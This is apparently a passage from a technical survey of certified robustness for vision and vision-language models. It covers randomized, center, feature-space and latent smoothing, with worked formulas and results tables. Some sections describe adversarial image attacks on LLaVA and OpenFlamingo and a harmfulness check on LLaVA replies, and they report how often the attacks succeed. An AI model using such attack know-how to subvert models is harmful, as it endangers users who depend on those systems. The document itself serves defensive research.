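Request 7 could not be certified. Random noise alone, without any attack, led the model to give mostly harmful replies. Smoothing preserves what the base model does most often, so it cannot make the model refuse a request that it does not already tend to refuse.

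Gemma had to output one word, true if the reply was harmful and false if not. It received only the reply, without the request or the image, so it could not detect a reply that is harmful only as an answer to a particular question. Seferis and colleagues assume that Gemma is almost perfectly accurate and report no comparison with human labels. Their radii are therefore valid for the combined system of LLaVA and Gemma. Whether they also hold for replies that are truly harmless depends on error rates that nobody has measured for this pair of models.

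### From one command to a whole run

A robot makes many decisions in a row, so the chance that at least one certificate is wrong grows. With α = 0.001 for each decision, that chance can be as high as 20% over a run of 200 decisions. Keeping the total at 0.1% requires α = 0.000005 for each decision, which somewhat reduces the certified radius.

The second is that each action determines what the camera sees next. If every decision in a run has a certificate that covers the attacker's change to the camera image, the robot takes the same actions as it would have without the attack. After the first decision without such a certificate, the robot may end up somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, and later certificates apply only to the situations it then meets.

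The certificate also applies only if the robot runs the smoothed policy, which may perform much worse. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing with σ = 0.10 reduced the success rate without attacks to about 65%. The authors therefore deployed the unsmoothed policy, which has no certificate. They reported the certified radius only as a check on how smoothly the trained policy behaves, which is a reasonable use of it.

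Most current vision-language-action models do not choose from a list. They output sequences of continuous values, such as positions and joint movements, and two noisy copies almost never give identical numbers. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, address both this and the problem of whole runs, though for a different attack, in which someone places an adversarial patch in the scene. Their method hides parts of the camera image behind masks, arranged so that at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it is:

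1. Compute an action with one mask in place.
2. Add each mask in turn as a second mask and compute the action again.
3. Accept the first action if it stays within a set tolerance of all the others, and otherwise repeat with a different first mask.

One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, so an accepted action is close to one that the attacker could not influence. Lu and colleagues certify a run only if every decision in it passes. They use clean runs to set the tolerance so that the method rejects a new clean run with at most a chosen probability. The certificate shows that the actions were consistent, but showing that the robot completes its task requires a further condition.

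### Center smoothing for outputs with a distance

Accepting outputs that are close instead of equal also works with Gaussian noise. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) develops this approach for any output with a distance measure, such as a position, a bounding box or an image. The user chooses an attack size *r*, and the method returns a bound on how far any attack of ℓ2 length up to *r* can move the smoothed output.

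The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the base model's outputs on noisy copies. In practice the procedure is:

1. Run the base model on several thousand noisy copies and pick the output with the smallest median distance to the others. This approximates the centre.
2. Run it on a fresh batch to check that the ball around this output contains about half of the outputs, and abstain if it does not.
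3. Run it on another fresh batch and find the distance *R* from the centre within which a large share of the outputs lies.
4. Certify that no attack of length up to *r* moves the smoothed output by more than 3*R*.

The share in the third step comes from the same bound as the radius for classes. An output counts as a "yes" if it lies within *R* of the centre. An attack of length *r* can lower the share of "yes" outputs by at most a known amount, so the share before the attack must be high enough to stay above one half after it. With Kumar and Goldstein's settings, it must be about 87% when *r* equals σ and 98% when *r* is 2σ, plus a small allowance for sampling error.

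After the attack, the ball of radius *R* around the old centre still holds more than half of the outputs. The new centre is the centre of the smallest ball that holds half of the outputs, so that ball has a radius of at most *R*. The two balls' shares of the outputs add up to more than 100%, so the balls must overlap, and by the triangle inequality their centres are at most 2*R* apart. Using an approximate centre raises the bound to 3*R*.

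If a robot model places the gripper within 2 cm of the centre on 90% of noisy copies, no attack of length σ can move the smoothed target by more than 6 cm.

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on a face detector that draws a box around each face. With *r* between 0.1 and 0.5 and σ set to half of *r*, the median certificate guaranteed that the box for an attacked image would overlap the original box by at least 80%. The error rate was 1%, and each image took one to three minutes on one consumer GPU.

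#### When to use groups instead

Center smoothing suits outputs that vary gradually around one value. Outliers affect it less than they affect an average, because moving a few outputs far away does not move the smallest ball. It works badly when the outputs form two separate groups. If half of the noisy copies lead a robot to pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a ball with 87% of the outputs has to include some from both groups, and the bound becomes too large to be useful. A vote between the two groups would at least result in an explicit abstention. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) combines the two ideas by discarding outliers and then averaging within each group of outputs. Its theorem assumes that the groups are already defined, so the user still has to choose a grouping that does not depend on the certification sample.

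For free text, the obvious distance is between sentence embeddings, but the factor of three greatly weakens the guarantee here. Cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) satisfies only a weaker form of the triangle inequality, so the final bound grows from 3*R* to 10*R*. In the tests by Hoche and colleagues, contradictory answers had an average similarity of 0.91, or a distance of 0.09. To rule out a contradiction at that distance, *R* would have to be below 0.009, so most noisy copies would need to give replies with a similarity above 0.991 to the centre. Euclidean distance between normalised embeddings obeys the ordinary triangle inequality but leads to almost the same requirement. Paraphrases of a correct answer are unlikely to be that close. Grouping by meaning, with a fixed reference answer and a strict oracle, is therefore the better choice for text until an embedding separates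 contradictions from paraphrases by a much wider margin.

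## Certifying the features of an image encoder

Certificates for labels, harm verdicts and groups of answers each cover one task, so a new task needs a new certificate. A guarantee about an image encoder's output could serve many tasks, because CLIP compares that output with texts, image search compares it with stored images, and LLaVA passes visual features to a language model. The smoothed encoder still adds noise to the image, but it averages the embeddings of the noisy copies instead of counting votes. The certificate bounds how far an attack can move that average.

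### Smoothed embeddings and the nearest prototype

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova et al., 2022) applies randomized smoothing to the embeddings of models that recognise a class from one or a few examples. Such a model averages the embeddings of a class's examples into a prototype and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype.

Randomized smoothing replaces an encoder *f* with *g*, where *g*(*x*) is the average of *f*(*x* + ε) over Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. As the image moves in a given direction, *g* changes at a rate equal to the average of the product of *f*(*x* + ε) and the component of ε in that direction, divided by σ². The embeddings from *f* have length one and the noise component has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π), so the rate is at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ, however many coordinates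 the embedding has.

To change the class, an attacker has to push *g*(*x*) across the boundary between the nearest prototype *c*₁ and some other prototype *c*₂. The distance to that boundary is

γ = (‖*c*₂ − *g*(*x*)‖² − ‖*c*₁ − *g*(*x*)‖²) / (2‖*c*₂ − *c*₁‖)

The paper prints the last norm squared, but its derivation gives it unsquared. Dividing γ by the maximum rate gives a certified radius of 1.25σγ.

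Pautov and colleagues compute γ only for the two prototypes closest to *g*(*x*), which can overstate the radius. Suppose all prototypes have length one, and *g*(*x*) has an inner product of 0.70 with the winner, 0.50 with the runner-up and 0.475 with a third prototype. If the runner-up closely resembles the winner (cosine 0.95) and the third is unrelated to it (cosine 0), *g*(*x*) is 0.63 from the winner's boundary with the runner-up but only 0.16 from its boundary with the third. Using the runner-up therefore makes the radius four times too large. Computing γ for every competitor and taking the smallest value avoids this error.

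Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, derive a larger radius for the same classifier. They turn the comparison between two prototypes of length one into a score between 0 and 1:

φ = ½ + ⟨*g*(*x*), *c*₁ − *c*₂⟩ / (2‖*c*₁ − *c*₂‖)

This is an average over the noise, so the theorem for averaged scores applies. The image stays closer to *c*₁ as long as φ exceeds one half, which gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(φ). Since φ equals ½ + γ/2, the two radii are easy to compare:

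| Distance to the boundary, γ | Radius of Pautov and colleagues | Radius of Korzh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.4 | 0.50σ | 0.52σ |
| 0.6 | 0.75σ | 0.84σ |
| 0.8 | 1.00σ | 1.28σ |
| 0.95 | 1.19σ | 1.96σ |

The older radius cannot exceed 1.25σ because it assumes that the embedding moves at its maximum rate all the way to the boundary. Korzh and colleagues applied their version to voice recordings, but the proof does not depend on the kind of input. Their version also uses only the two nearest prototypes, so the same correction applies.

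Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, treat image search, where the query's nearest neighbour in a gallery should show the same class. Let *d* be the distance from the query to the nearest gallery image of a wrong class, minus the distance to the nearest one of the right class. If an attack moves the smoothed embedding by less than *d*/2, the nearest neighbour still has the right class, though it may be a different image. Wu and colleagues bound the movement by comparing the two clouds of noisy copies. For embeddings of length one, an attack δ moves the average by at most

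2(2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1)

which gives a radius of 2σΦ⁻¹(½ + *d*/8). With *d* = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25.

#### Estimating distances from samples

The squared distance from a sampled average to a prototype is a biased estimate, because sampling noise adds to it. Pautov and colleagues avoid the bias by drawing two independent averages, subtracting the prototype from each, and taking the inner product of the results. The expected value of this product is exactly the squared distance from the true average to the prototype.

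The experiments used a small convolutional network on photographs of birds and on few-shot versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-100, with 500 images from each dataset. At α = 0.001, the procedure failed to certify between 1.2% and 3.4% of the images because it could not determine which prototypes were closest. On the bird photographs, certification took 0.04 seconds per image with 1,000 samples and 4.7 seconds with 100,000.

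The stated error rate, about 0.6% for five classes, is somewhat too low because the procedure keeps drawing samples until the confidence intervals separate and uses the same α at every check.

### A bound on cosine similarity

A radius certified for one set of prototypes still applies to only one task. Xia and colleagues' Feature-Space Smoothing first certifies the encoder alone, guaranteeing that the smoothed features of an attacked image point in nearly the same direction as the features of the clean image.

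The certificate rests on one number per image, the Gaussian robustness score:

S = ½(1 + average of cos(*f*(*x* + ε), *f*(*x*)))

A score of 1 means that noise never changes the direction of the features. The bound follows in four steps:

1. Fix *f*(*x*), the features of the clean image without noise, as a reference vector. For any image, take the cosine between its features and this reference, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. At *x*, the average of this score over the noise is S.
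2. By the theorem for averaged scores, an attack of ℓ2 length at most ε leaves the averaged score at Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) or higher.
3. Undo the rescaling. The inner product of the attacked image's averaged features *g*(*x′*) with the reference is at least 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1.
4. Divide by the length of *g*(*x′*) to turn the inner product into a cosine. An average of vectors of length one has length at most one, so the division can only increase a positive number.

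The result is

cos(*g*(*x′*), *f*(*x*)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

The theorem requires Φ⁻¹(S) to exceed ε/σ so that the right-hand side is positive in the last step. If it were negative, dividing by a length below one would make it even lower, and the true cosine could fall below the stated bound.

Take S = 0.95, σ = 0.5 and an attack of length 0.25. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.64 and ε/σ is 0.5, so the bound is 2Φ(1.14) − 1, or about 0.75. Solving for the attack size at which the bound falls to 0.5 gives

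R = σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75))

which is 0.5 × (1.64 − 0.67), or about 0.49.

#### Which two vectors the bound compares

The bound compares a smoothed vector with an unsmoothed one, which matters in deployment. The user receives an image that may already be altered and computes S on it. The theorem then shows that the smoothed features of the original image are close to the unsmoothed features of the received one. But the system uses the smoothed features of the received image, so the user wants to know how close those are to the smoothed features of the original.

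The bound of Wu and colleagues directly limits the distance between the two smoothed vectors to 0.39 when ε/σ = 0.5. When S = 0.95, the smoothed vector at the received image has a length of at least 2S − 1 = 0.9. The angle between the two vectors is therefore at most 26 degrees, so their cosine is at least 0.90. Applying the theorem of Xia and colleagues and adding up the angles would guarantee a cosine of only 0.38. The older bound of Wu and colleagues is better for a system that uses smoothed features throughout.

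### From cosine similarity to retrieval

In image-text retrieval, the model returns the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's features. Xia and colleagues derive a radius within which the returned text cannot change.

Let the clean features have similarity *a*_y with the top text and *a*_k with a competitor, and let the two texts have similarity ρ with each other. The directions equally similar to both texts form a flat boundary at right angles to the difference between the text embeddings. That difference has length √(2(1 − ρ)), so the clean features lie at a distance of (*a*_y − *a*_k)/√(2(1 − ρ)) from the boundary. The cosine between the clean features and the nearest point on the boundary is

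γ_k = √(1 − (*a*_y − *a*_k)² / (2(1 − ρ)))

As long as the attacked features have a cosine above γ_k with the clean ones, they cannot have crossed the boundary. Write γ* for the largest γ_k over all competitors. The radius is then

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ*)/2))

This formula requires very stable features. Suppose the top text scores 0.30, the runner-up scores 0.25, and the two texts have a similarity of 0.8. Then γ* is √(1 − 0.0025/0.4) = 0.997, so the features may turn by only 4.5 degrees. The radius is positive only if S exceeds 0.998. At σ = 0.5, S = 0.999 gives a radius of only 0.07, and a radius of 0.25 requires S = 0.9997.

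CLIP often scores competing captions this closely, which explains why retrieval radii are small on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The largest radii that Xia and colleagues report on COCO would require wider gaps between caption scores than CLIP usually gives, so they are worth recomputing before anyone relies on them.

The current formula is already much better than the one in an earlier version of the paper, which bounded each text's score separately, as if an attack could lower one and raise the other by the maximum at the same time. In this example, the earlier formula would allow a turn of only 1.5 degrees.

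#### Certifying the ranking directly

Most of the remaining loss comes from going through the unsmoothed features. Korzh and colleagues compute their radius from the smoothed embedding's scores, without using S. If the gap of 0.05 remains after averaging, φ is 0.54 and the radius is 0.10σ, or 0.05 at σ = 0.5. That is also small, but it is positive whenever the smoothed encoder ranks the right text first. The cosine route gives a larger radius only when S is above about 0.9989.

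The direct route also needs far less storage than caching the embeddings, as Nirala and colleagues do, because φ depends on the noisy copies only through their average embedding. A user can store only this average and certify new texts later, provided the texts do not depend on the sample and α covers every comparison.

The cosine bound is still useful when the later task is unknown, or for comparing encoders without choosing a task. For a known list of texts, the direct radius is usually the one to compute.

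### The Gaussian Smoothness Booster

Xia and colleagues raise the S of a pretrained encoder with the Gaussian Smoothness Booster, which adds two small networks and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged.

A denoiser in front of the encoder receives the noisy image and the noise level. It is a U-Net, a standard network for image-to-image tasks, and takes up about 10 MB. It is trained both to restore the pixels and to bring the encoder's features closer to those of the clean image.

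A feature mapper after the encoder then adds a correction to the features. It is trained to bring noisy features closer to the clean ones, to keep their mean and spread unchanged, and to leave features unchanged when there is no noise. The last two aims matter for multimodal models because their language model was trained on the original features and would not work properly with features that were stable but different.

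Training needs no labels because the clean image's features are the target. As in denoised smoothing, the added networks count as part of the base model, so the certificate still holds. The corrected features have to be rescaled to length one before averaging.

Xia and colleagues apply the method to the encoders of CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, three families of image-text models. The following results for CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder are averages over 500 ImageNet images, with 10,000 samples per image. They come from the earlier version of the paper and are consistent with the current theorem.

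| Encoder | σ | Cosine bound at ε = 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Average radius for cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.31 | −0.06 | – | 0.31 |
| CLIP with booster | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.15 | – | 0.38 |
| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| CLIP with booster | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

Doubling the noise nearly doubles the radius with the booster but adds almost nothing without it, because the unboosted features become less stable as fast as σ grows. Solving for S from the radii at σ = 0.5 gives a typical value of about 0.91 without the booster and 0.98 with it, a large gain but still well short of the 0.998 in the retrieval example. The negative averages are not cosine bounds, because the theorem does not apply to images whose value is below zero.

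Both networks contribute. In a separate comparison at σ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.41 with neither, 0.46 with the denoiser alone, 0.51 with the mapper alone and 0.69 with both. (The starting figure should match the 0.33 in the table, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

### Feature bounds against ordinary votes

For a fixed list of classes, the alternative is ordinary smoothing, which counts votes. The earlier version of the paper compared the two methods on 500 images from ten ImageNet classes, using the boosted CLIP encoder for both. Ordinary smoothing had a linear classifier on top of the features, and feature smoothing had one learned prototype per class. These are the reported certified accuracies at σ = 0.25, in percent:

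| Method | ℓ2 radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 93.4 | 86.2 | 81.0 | 75.4 | 66.5 |
| Feature-Space Smoothing | 94.2 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 85.8 | 72.0 |

The second row conflicts with the cosine bounds in the previous table. At σ = 0.25, the theorem covers an attack of length 0.75 only if Φ⁻¹(S) is above 3, and any image that meets this condition has a cosine bound of at least 0.68 for an attack of length 0.5. If 72% of images met it and all the others had the lowest possible value, −1, the average bound at 0.5 would still be at least 0.21, but the reported average is 0.15.

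The different ImageNet images used in the two tests seem unlikely to explain such a large difference. A more likely cause is an error in the appendix of the earlier version, which states the classification bound with ε instead of ε/σ. At σ = 0.25, an attack of length 0.75 then counts as 0.75 when it should count as 3. The current version divides by σ.

The cosine bounds also suggest that votes should certify labels better than cosine similarity does. Suppose the ten prototypes are as far apart as possible and an image's features lie exactly on one of them. With S = 0.986, a typical value for boosted CLIP at this noise level, the cosine bound certifies a radius of 0.31. Ordinary smoothing, which uses votes, certified 81% of the images at the larger radius of 0.375. A cosine bound must cover every change in the features' direction, including the many that would not change the label, whereas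 votes are affected only by changes of label.

### Sampling error in the score

The theorem uses the exact S, but Xia and colleagues substitute an estimate from 10,000 samples and state no confidence bound for it. Their baseline, ordinary smoothing, does use a lower confidence bound, so it is at a disadvantage in the comparison.

A lower bound on S is easy to add with Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.019 below the estimate. An estimated S of 0.95 becomes 0.931, and the radius for a cosine of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 falls from 0.49 to 0.41.

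In the retrieval example, the correction rules out a certificate by the cosine route with 10,000 samples. Even if all the noisy copies had exactly the features of the clean image, Hoeffding's bound on S would be 0.981 and the empirical Bernstein bound 0.9982, both below the required 0.9984. A case like this needs more samples, and 100,000 would be enough if the features are very stable. The correction affects the direct route less. In the same example, it lowers φ from 0.54 to 0.52, which halves the radius but leaves it above zero.

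The features also have sampling error, because the theorem covers the exact average and a deployed encoder returns an average over a finite sample. Wu and colleagues bound this error. For an embedding with 768 coordinates, the average of 10,000 samples is within 0.06 of the exact average with 99.9% probability.

### Attacks on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

Xia and colleagues also place the smoothed encoder inside two multimodal models, LLaVA 1.5 and OpenFlamingo, and attack them. These tests are empirical and don't certify any of the generated text.

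The attacks alter each pixel value by up to 16/255 to make the image's features resemble those of a target image. The attacker knows the weights of the encoder and the booster. The defence uses σ = 0.25 and averages only eight noisy copies. This takes 0.89 seconds per image, compared with 0.53 seconds for one copy.

The table shows how LLaVA classified 500 images from ten ImageNet classes under FOA-Attack. FARE and TeCoA are versions of CLIP's encoder trained on adversarial images. The cosine column compares the features of the attacked image with those of the clean one.

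| Encoder | Cosine | Correct answers | Attacker's chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.44 | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| FARE | 0.52 | 24.8% | 39.8% |
| TeCoA | 0.63 | 29.0% | 20.0% |
| Original, smoothed with booster | 0.60 | 87.2% | 0.2% |
| FARE, smoothed with booster | 0.68 | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| TeCoA, smoothed with booster | 0.71 | 58.8% | 0.8% |

The gain is large, and most of it comes from adding noise and averaging, since the smoothed original encoder gave 70.4% correct answers even without the booster. On 100 images, the share of acceptable captions also rose, from 1% to 65% for LLaVA and from 1% to 57% for OpenFlamingo. A language model scored how well each caption matched the one for the clean image. On 100 science questions, LLaVA's accuracy under attack rose from 22% to 43%, compared with 54% without an attack.

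The defence weakens against larger changes. At 32/255, LLaVA with the smoothed original encoder classified 35.2% of images correctly and gave the attacker's answer for 24.2%. Xia and colleagues ran the attacks in their original configurations, which target features rather than the final answer. An attack that targeted the averaging or the answer itself might do more damage.

A guarantee that the cosine stays above 0.5 does not guarantee a correct answer. The cosine column shows that TeCoA's features stay closer to their clean versions than those of the smoothed original encoder, yet LLaVA answers correctly only a third as often with TeCoA. Xia and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, which shifts the features away from those the language model was trained on.

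#### Why the certificate does not reach the text

The certified figures for CLIP apply to its global embedding, a single vector for the whole image. LLaVA's language model receives several hundred vectors, one for each patch of the image, taken from an earlier layer of the encoder. The theorem could cover these too, for instance by concatenating them and scaling the result to unit length, but the resulting vector would have its own S. A cosine bound on that vector would still allow a few patches to change completely, and it would not limit the vector's length before scaling, which is also part of the language model's input.

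Eight samples are also too few for any certificate, because the theorem requires S to be above one half and even eight perfect scores give a lower bound of only 0.42 at α = 0.001. A user could certify the exact average separately with many more samples, but the model would still use an average of eight. At S = 0.95, the typical distance between the two averages is up to 0.15, and with eight samples the 99.9% bound of Wu and colleagues is too wide to exclude anything.

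Certifying the patch features would not by itself certify the language model's reply. That would also require a proof of how much the model's output can change when its visual input changes by a given amount. Xia and colleagues leave open-ended generation to future work.

Finally, the certified figures cover much smaller image changes than the attacked figures. In the ten-class test, smoothed CLIP with the booster and σ = 0.5 kept 89.6% accuracy under FOA-Attack, compared with 91.0% on clean images. An attack of 16/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 24 on a 224 × 224 image, while boosted CLIP has an average certified radius of 0.38 at the same noise level. The certified accuracy is zero for changes as large as the attack's, so the accuracy under the worst possible attack could be anywhere between 0% and 89.6%.

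## Adding noise inside the model's embeddings

Feature-Space Smoothing adds noise to the pixels and averages the encoder's output. Noise can also be added after the encoder has turned the input into embeddings. Each noisy copy then passes only through the remaining layers, so the encoder runs once per input instead of thousands of times. The vote and the radius formula stay the same, but the radius now measures distance between embeddings, not the size of the attacker's changes to pixels or words.

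### From a latent radius to an image radius

The model is *f*(*x*) = *f*_c(*f*_e(*x*)), where *f*_e is the encoder and *f*_c is everything after it. The smoothed model adds Gaussian noise to *f*_e(*x*), runs *f*_c on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The radius theorem, applied to *f*_c alone, gives a latent radius *R* such that the answer stays the same as long as the embedding moves by less than *R*.

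Extending the guarantee to changes in the image also requires the encoder's Lipschitz constant *L*, the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch the distance between two images. An image change δ moves the embedding by at most *L*‖δ‖, so the answer is certified if *L*‖δ‖ is below the embedding radius *R*. The certified radius for the image is therefore *R*/*L*.

A latent radius of 0.5 gives an input radius of 0.5 if *L* = 1, but only 0.01 if *L* = 50, which covers a change of less than three grey levels in a single pixel value. If *L* is unknown, the latent radius cannot be converted into an input radius.

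A latent radius also depends on the arbitrary scale of the embeddings. If we multiply every embedding and the noise by 50, and have *f*_c first divide its input by 50, the model gives the same answers, but *R* and *L* both become 50 times larger. Only their ratio, which stays the same, can measure robustness to changes in the image.

### Encoders that cannot stretch distances

Computing *L* exactly is usually infeasible for a deep network. The standard upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, as if every layer amplified the same change as much as it could. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 58.

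Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, avoid this calculation by building an encoder for which *L* is 1 by design. Its convolutions are orthogonal, which means that they preserve lengths, as a rotation does. One way to construct such a layer is the Cayley transform. Start with any matrix *A* for which *A*ᵀ = −*A*, and compute

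*Q* = (*I* − *A*)(*I* + *A*)⁻¹

*Q* is always orthogonal, so training can adjust *A* freely without losing the guarantee. A convolution corresponds to a very large matrix, but a Fourier transform splits it into one small matrix per frequency, and the Cayley transform can handle each of these separately. (For their experiments, Zeng and colleagues used a related construction that also guarantees orthogonality.)

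The activation functions and skip connections need changes too. The usual activation function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. Zeng and colleagues replace it with GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups and so preserves the vector's length. An ordinary skip connection adds a block's input to its output, which can double the distance between two inputs if the block itself has a constant of 1. Eight such connections could multiply the distance by 256. A weighted average of the block's input and output cannot increase it.

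The table compares adding noise to the image with adding it after an orthogonal encoder that makes up about half of the network. The average radius is measured in the image in both cases.

| Dataset | σ | Average radius, image noise | Latent noise | Accuracy, image noise | Latent noise | Seconds per image, image noise | Latent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 80.8% | 77.6% | 11.2 | 7.9 |
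| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 68.2% | 66.7% | 12.7 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 49.4% | 50.7% | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 73.9% | 69.7% | 99.8 | 47.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 71.9% | 68.5% | 87.7 | 48.1 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.85 | 69.2% | 65.1% | 87.9 | 46.9 |

Latent noise cut certification time by about a third on CIFAR-10 and by about half on ImageNet, where it also reduced the average radius by 9% to 19%. The time saved comes from skipping layers, not from working in a smaller space, since the CIFAR-10 embedding had about ten times as many coordinates as the image. The ImageNet accuracies barely fell as σ rose, while Cohen and colleagues' accuracies fell from 67% to 44% over the same range. This suggests that the two papers measured σ on different pixel scales, so the ImageNet radii are best compared only with each other.

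A deeper orthogonal encoder makes certification faster but reduces the certified radius. With 5 of 18 layers in the orthogonal part, the CIFAR-10 network certified about the same average radius as with image noise and took 7% to 24% less time. With 13 of 18, it took about half the time, but the average radius fell by 10% to 18%. Without noise, accuracy fell from 93% for the ordinary network to 79% for the one with 13 orthogonal layers. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because deep orthogonal networks are hard to train without batch normalisation and because a Lipschitz constant of 1 limits what the encoder can express.

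### Why a pretrained CLIP encoder has no such bound

CLIP's training did not limit *L*, and the encoders' architecture makes a useful bound hard to find afterwards. Most of the encoders are transformers, which repeatedly apply layer normalisation. This divides a vector by the standard deviation of its own entries, so it greatly magnifies small differences when the entries are nearly equal. With the usual constant of 0.00001 added to the variance, the magnification can reach 316. CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder has about 50 of these steps, and multiplying their worst cases gives a number with more than a hundred digits. Attention also makes *L* hard to bound, because it weights tokens by products of their vectors and so becomes more sensitive as the vectors grow.

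The true value of *L* is surely far smaller than that product, but a certificate needs a proven upper bound. Attacks give only a lower bound, because they show how far some particular image change moved the embedding. Replacing CLIP's layers with orthogonal ones would mean training a new encoder and losing the pretrained weights.

Averaging the encoder's output over pixel noise gives the 0.80/σ bound from Pautov and colleagues, but it takes thousands of encoder runs per image, which removes the speed advantage of latent noise.

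### A Gaussian mixture on CLIP features

A recent method for CLIP-type encoders drops the noise altogether. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, start from FARE-4, an adversarially trained CLIP encoder. They freeze it and train a few extra layers that map its features to 128 dimensions and push each class towards its own Gaussian cloud. Then they estimate the mean μᵢ, covariance Σᵢ and frequency πᵢ of each class *i*, and assign an embedding *z* to the class with the highest score:

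scoreᵢ(*z*) = −(*z* − μᵢ)ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹(*z* − μᵢ) − log det Σᵢ + 2 log πᵢ

The first term penalises distance from the class mean, relative to the spread of the class. The other two account for the size of that spread and how common the class is.

Because the score is a quadratic function, the certificate is a matter of algebra. Let *m* be the winner's lead over the runner-up. Moving *z* by a distance *r* reduces the winner's lead over any class by at most 2*cr* + κ*r*². Here *c* comes from the slopes of the scores at *z*, and κ from the differences in curvature between classes. The lead stays positive within the latent radius

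R = *m* / (*c* + √(*c*² + κ*m*))

For example, if two equally common classes have spherical clouds of variance 1 with centres 4 apart, and *z* sits at one centre, then *m* = 16, *c* = 4 and κ = 0. The radius is therefore 2, which is the distance from *z* to the midpoint between the centres.

This latent certificate needs no samples and has no error rate. It depends only on the fitted scores, so it holds even if the features are not Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption matters when predicting certified accuracy from the fitted mixture. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true feature distribution to the mixture is at most ε, certified accuracy on real data is at most √(ε/2) lower than on data drawn from the mixture. A divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of 10 percentage points, and at a divergence of 2 the bound guarantees nothing. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that every class passed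 a normality test, but this does not bound the divergence.

The weak point is again converting the latent radius into an image radius. The method divides the latent radius by a local Lipschitz constant, which it estimates with CLEVER. CLEVER samples slopes near the image and extrapolates to the steepest one. The samples can miss a steep spot, so the estimate may be too low and the image radius too large. The paper also prints the final formula with *L* multiplying only the square root instead of the whole denominator. Code that follows the printed formula would overstate the radius by up to a factor of two.

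The table gives the reported certified accuracies, in percent, next to results for smoothing that the paper uses as baselines.

| Dataset | Method | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing with adversarial training | 81.0 | 54.4 | 34.8 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian mixture | 84.5 | 78.2 | 40.5 | – |
| ImageNet | Diffusion denoiser | – | – | 54.3 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet | DensePure, a slower diffusion method | – | – | 67.0 | 42.2 |
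| ImageNet | Gaussian mixture | – | – | 45.7 | 31.1 |

The mixture took 2.7 minutes per ImageNet image, compared with 25.6 for the diffusion denoiser and 3.0 for ordinary smoothing. That is slow for a classifier without noise, presumably because estimating *L* takes most of the time. Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate the mixture's radii, while the smoothing results are certificates, so the mixture's 24-point lead on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 is less impressive than it would be if its radii were proven.

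### When the latent radius is the goal

The step back to pixels is unnecessary if the latent space describes the changes that matter. Fog, blur and new lighting alter every pixel by a lot, so no realistic ℓ2 ball contains them, and no simple formula describes them. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) learns these changes from pairs of original and altered images.

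They train a conditional variational autoencoder, a generator *g*(*z*, *x*) that takes an image *x* and a short code *z* and returns an altered image. Different codes produce different kinds and strengths of alteration. The learned perturbation set of *x* contains every image that *g* can produce from a code with norm at most ε.

Certifying a classifier over this set involves adding Gaussian noise to the code, running the generator, classifying the result and counting votes. The usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is then a distance between codes. The certificate needs no Lipschitz constant because the set of changes is a ball in code space.

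For CIFAR-10, the generator learned twelve corruptions, including blurs, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at their highest severity. Wong and Kolter chose three radii, 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain the codes of 25%, 50% and 75% of the corrupted images. With 10,000 samples per image, the certified accuracies were:

| σ | Accuracy on clean images | Radius 2.7 | 3.9 | 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
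| 1.22 | 94.0% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

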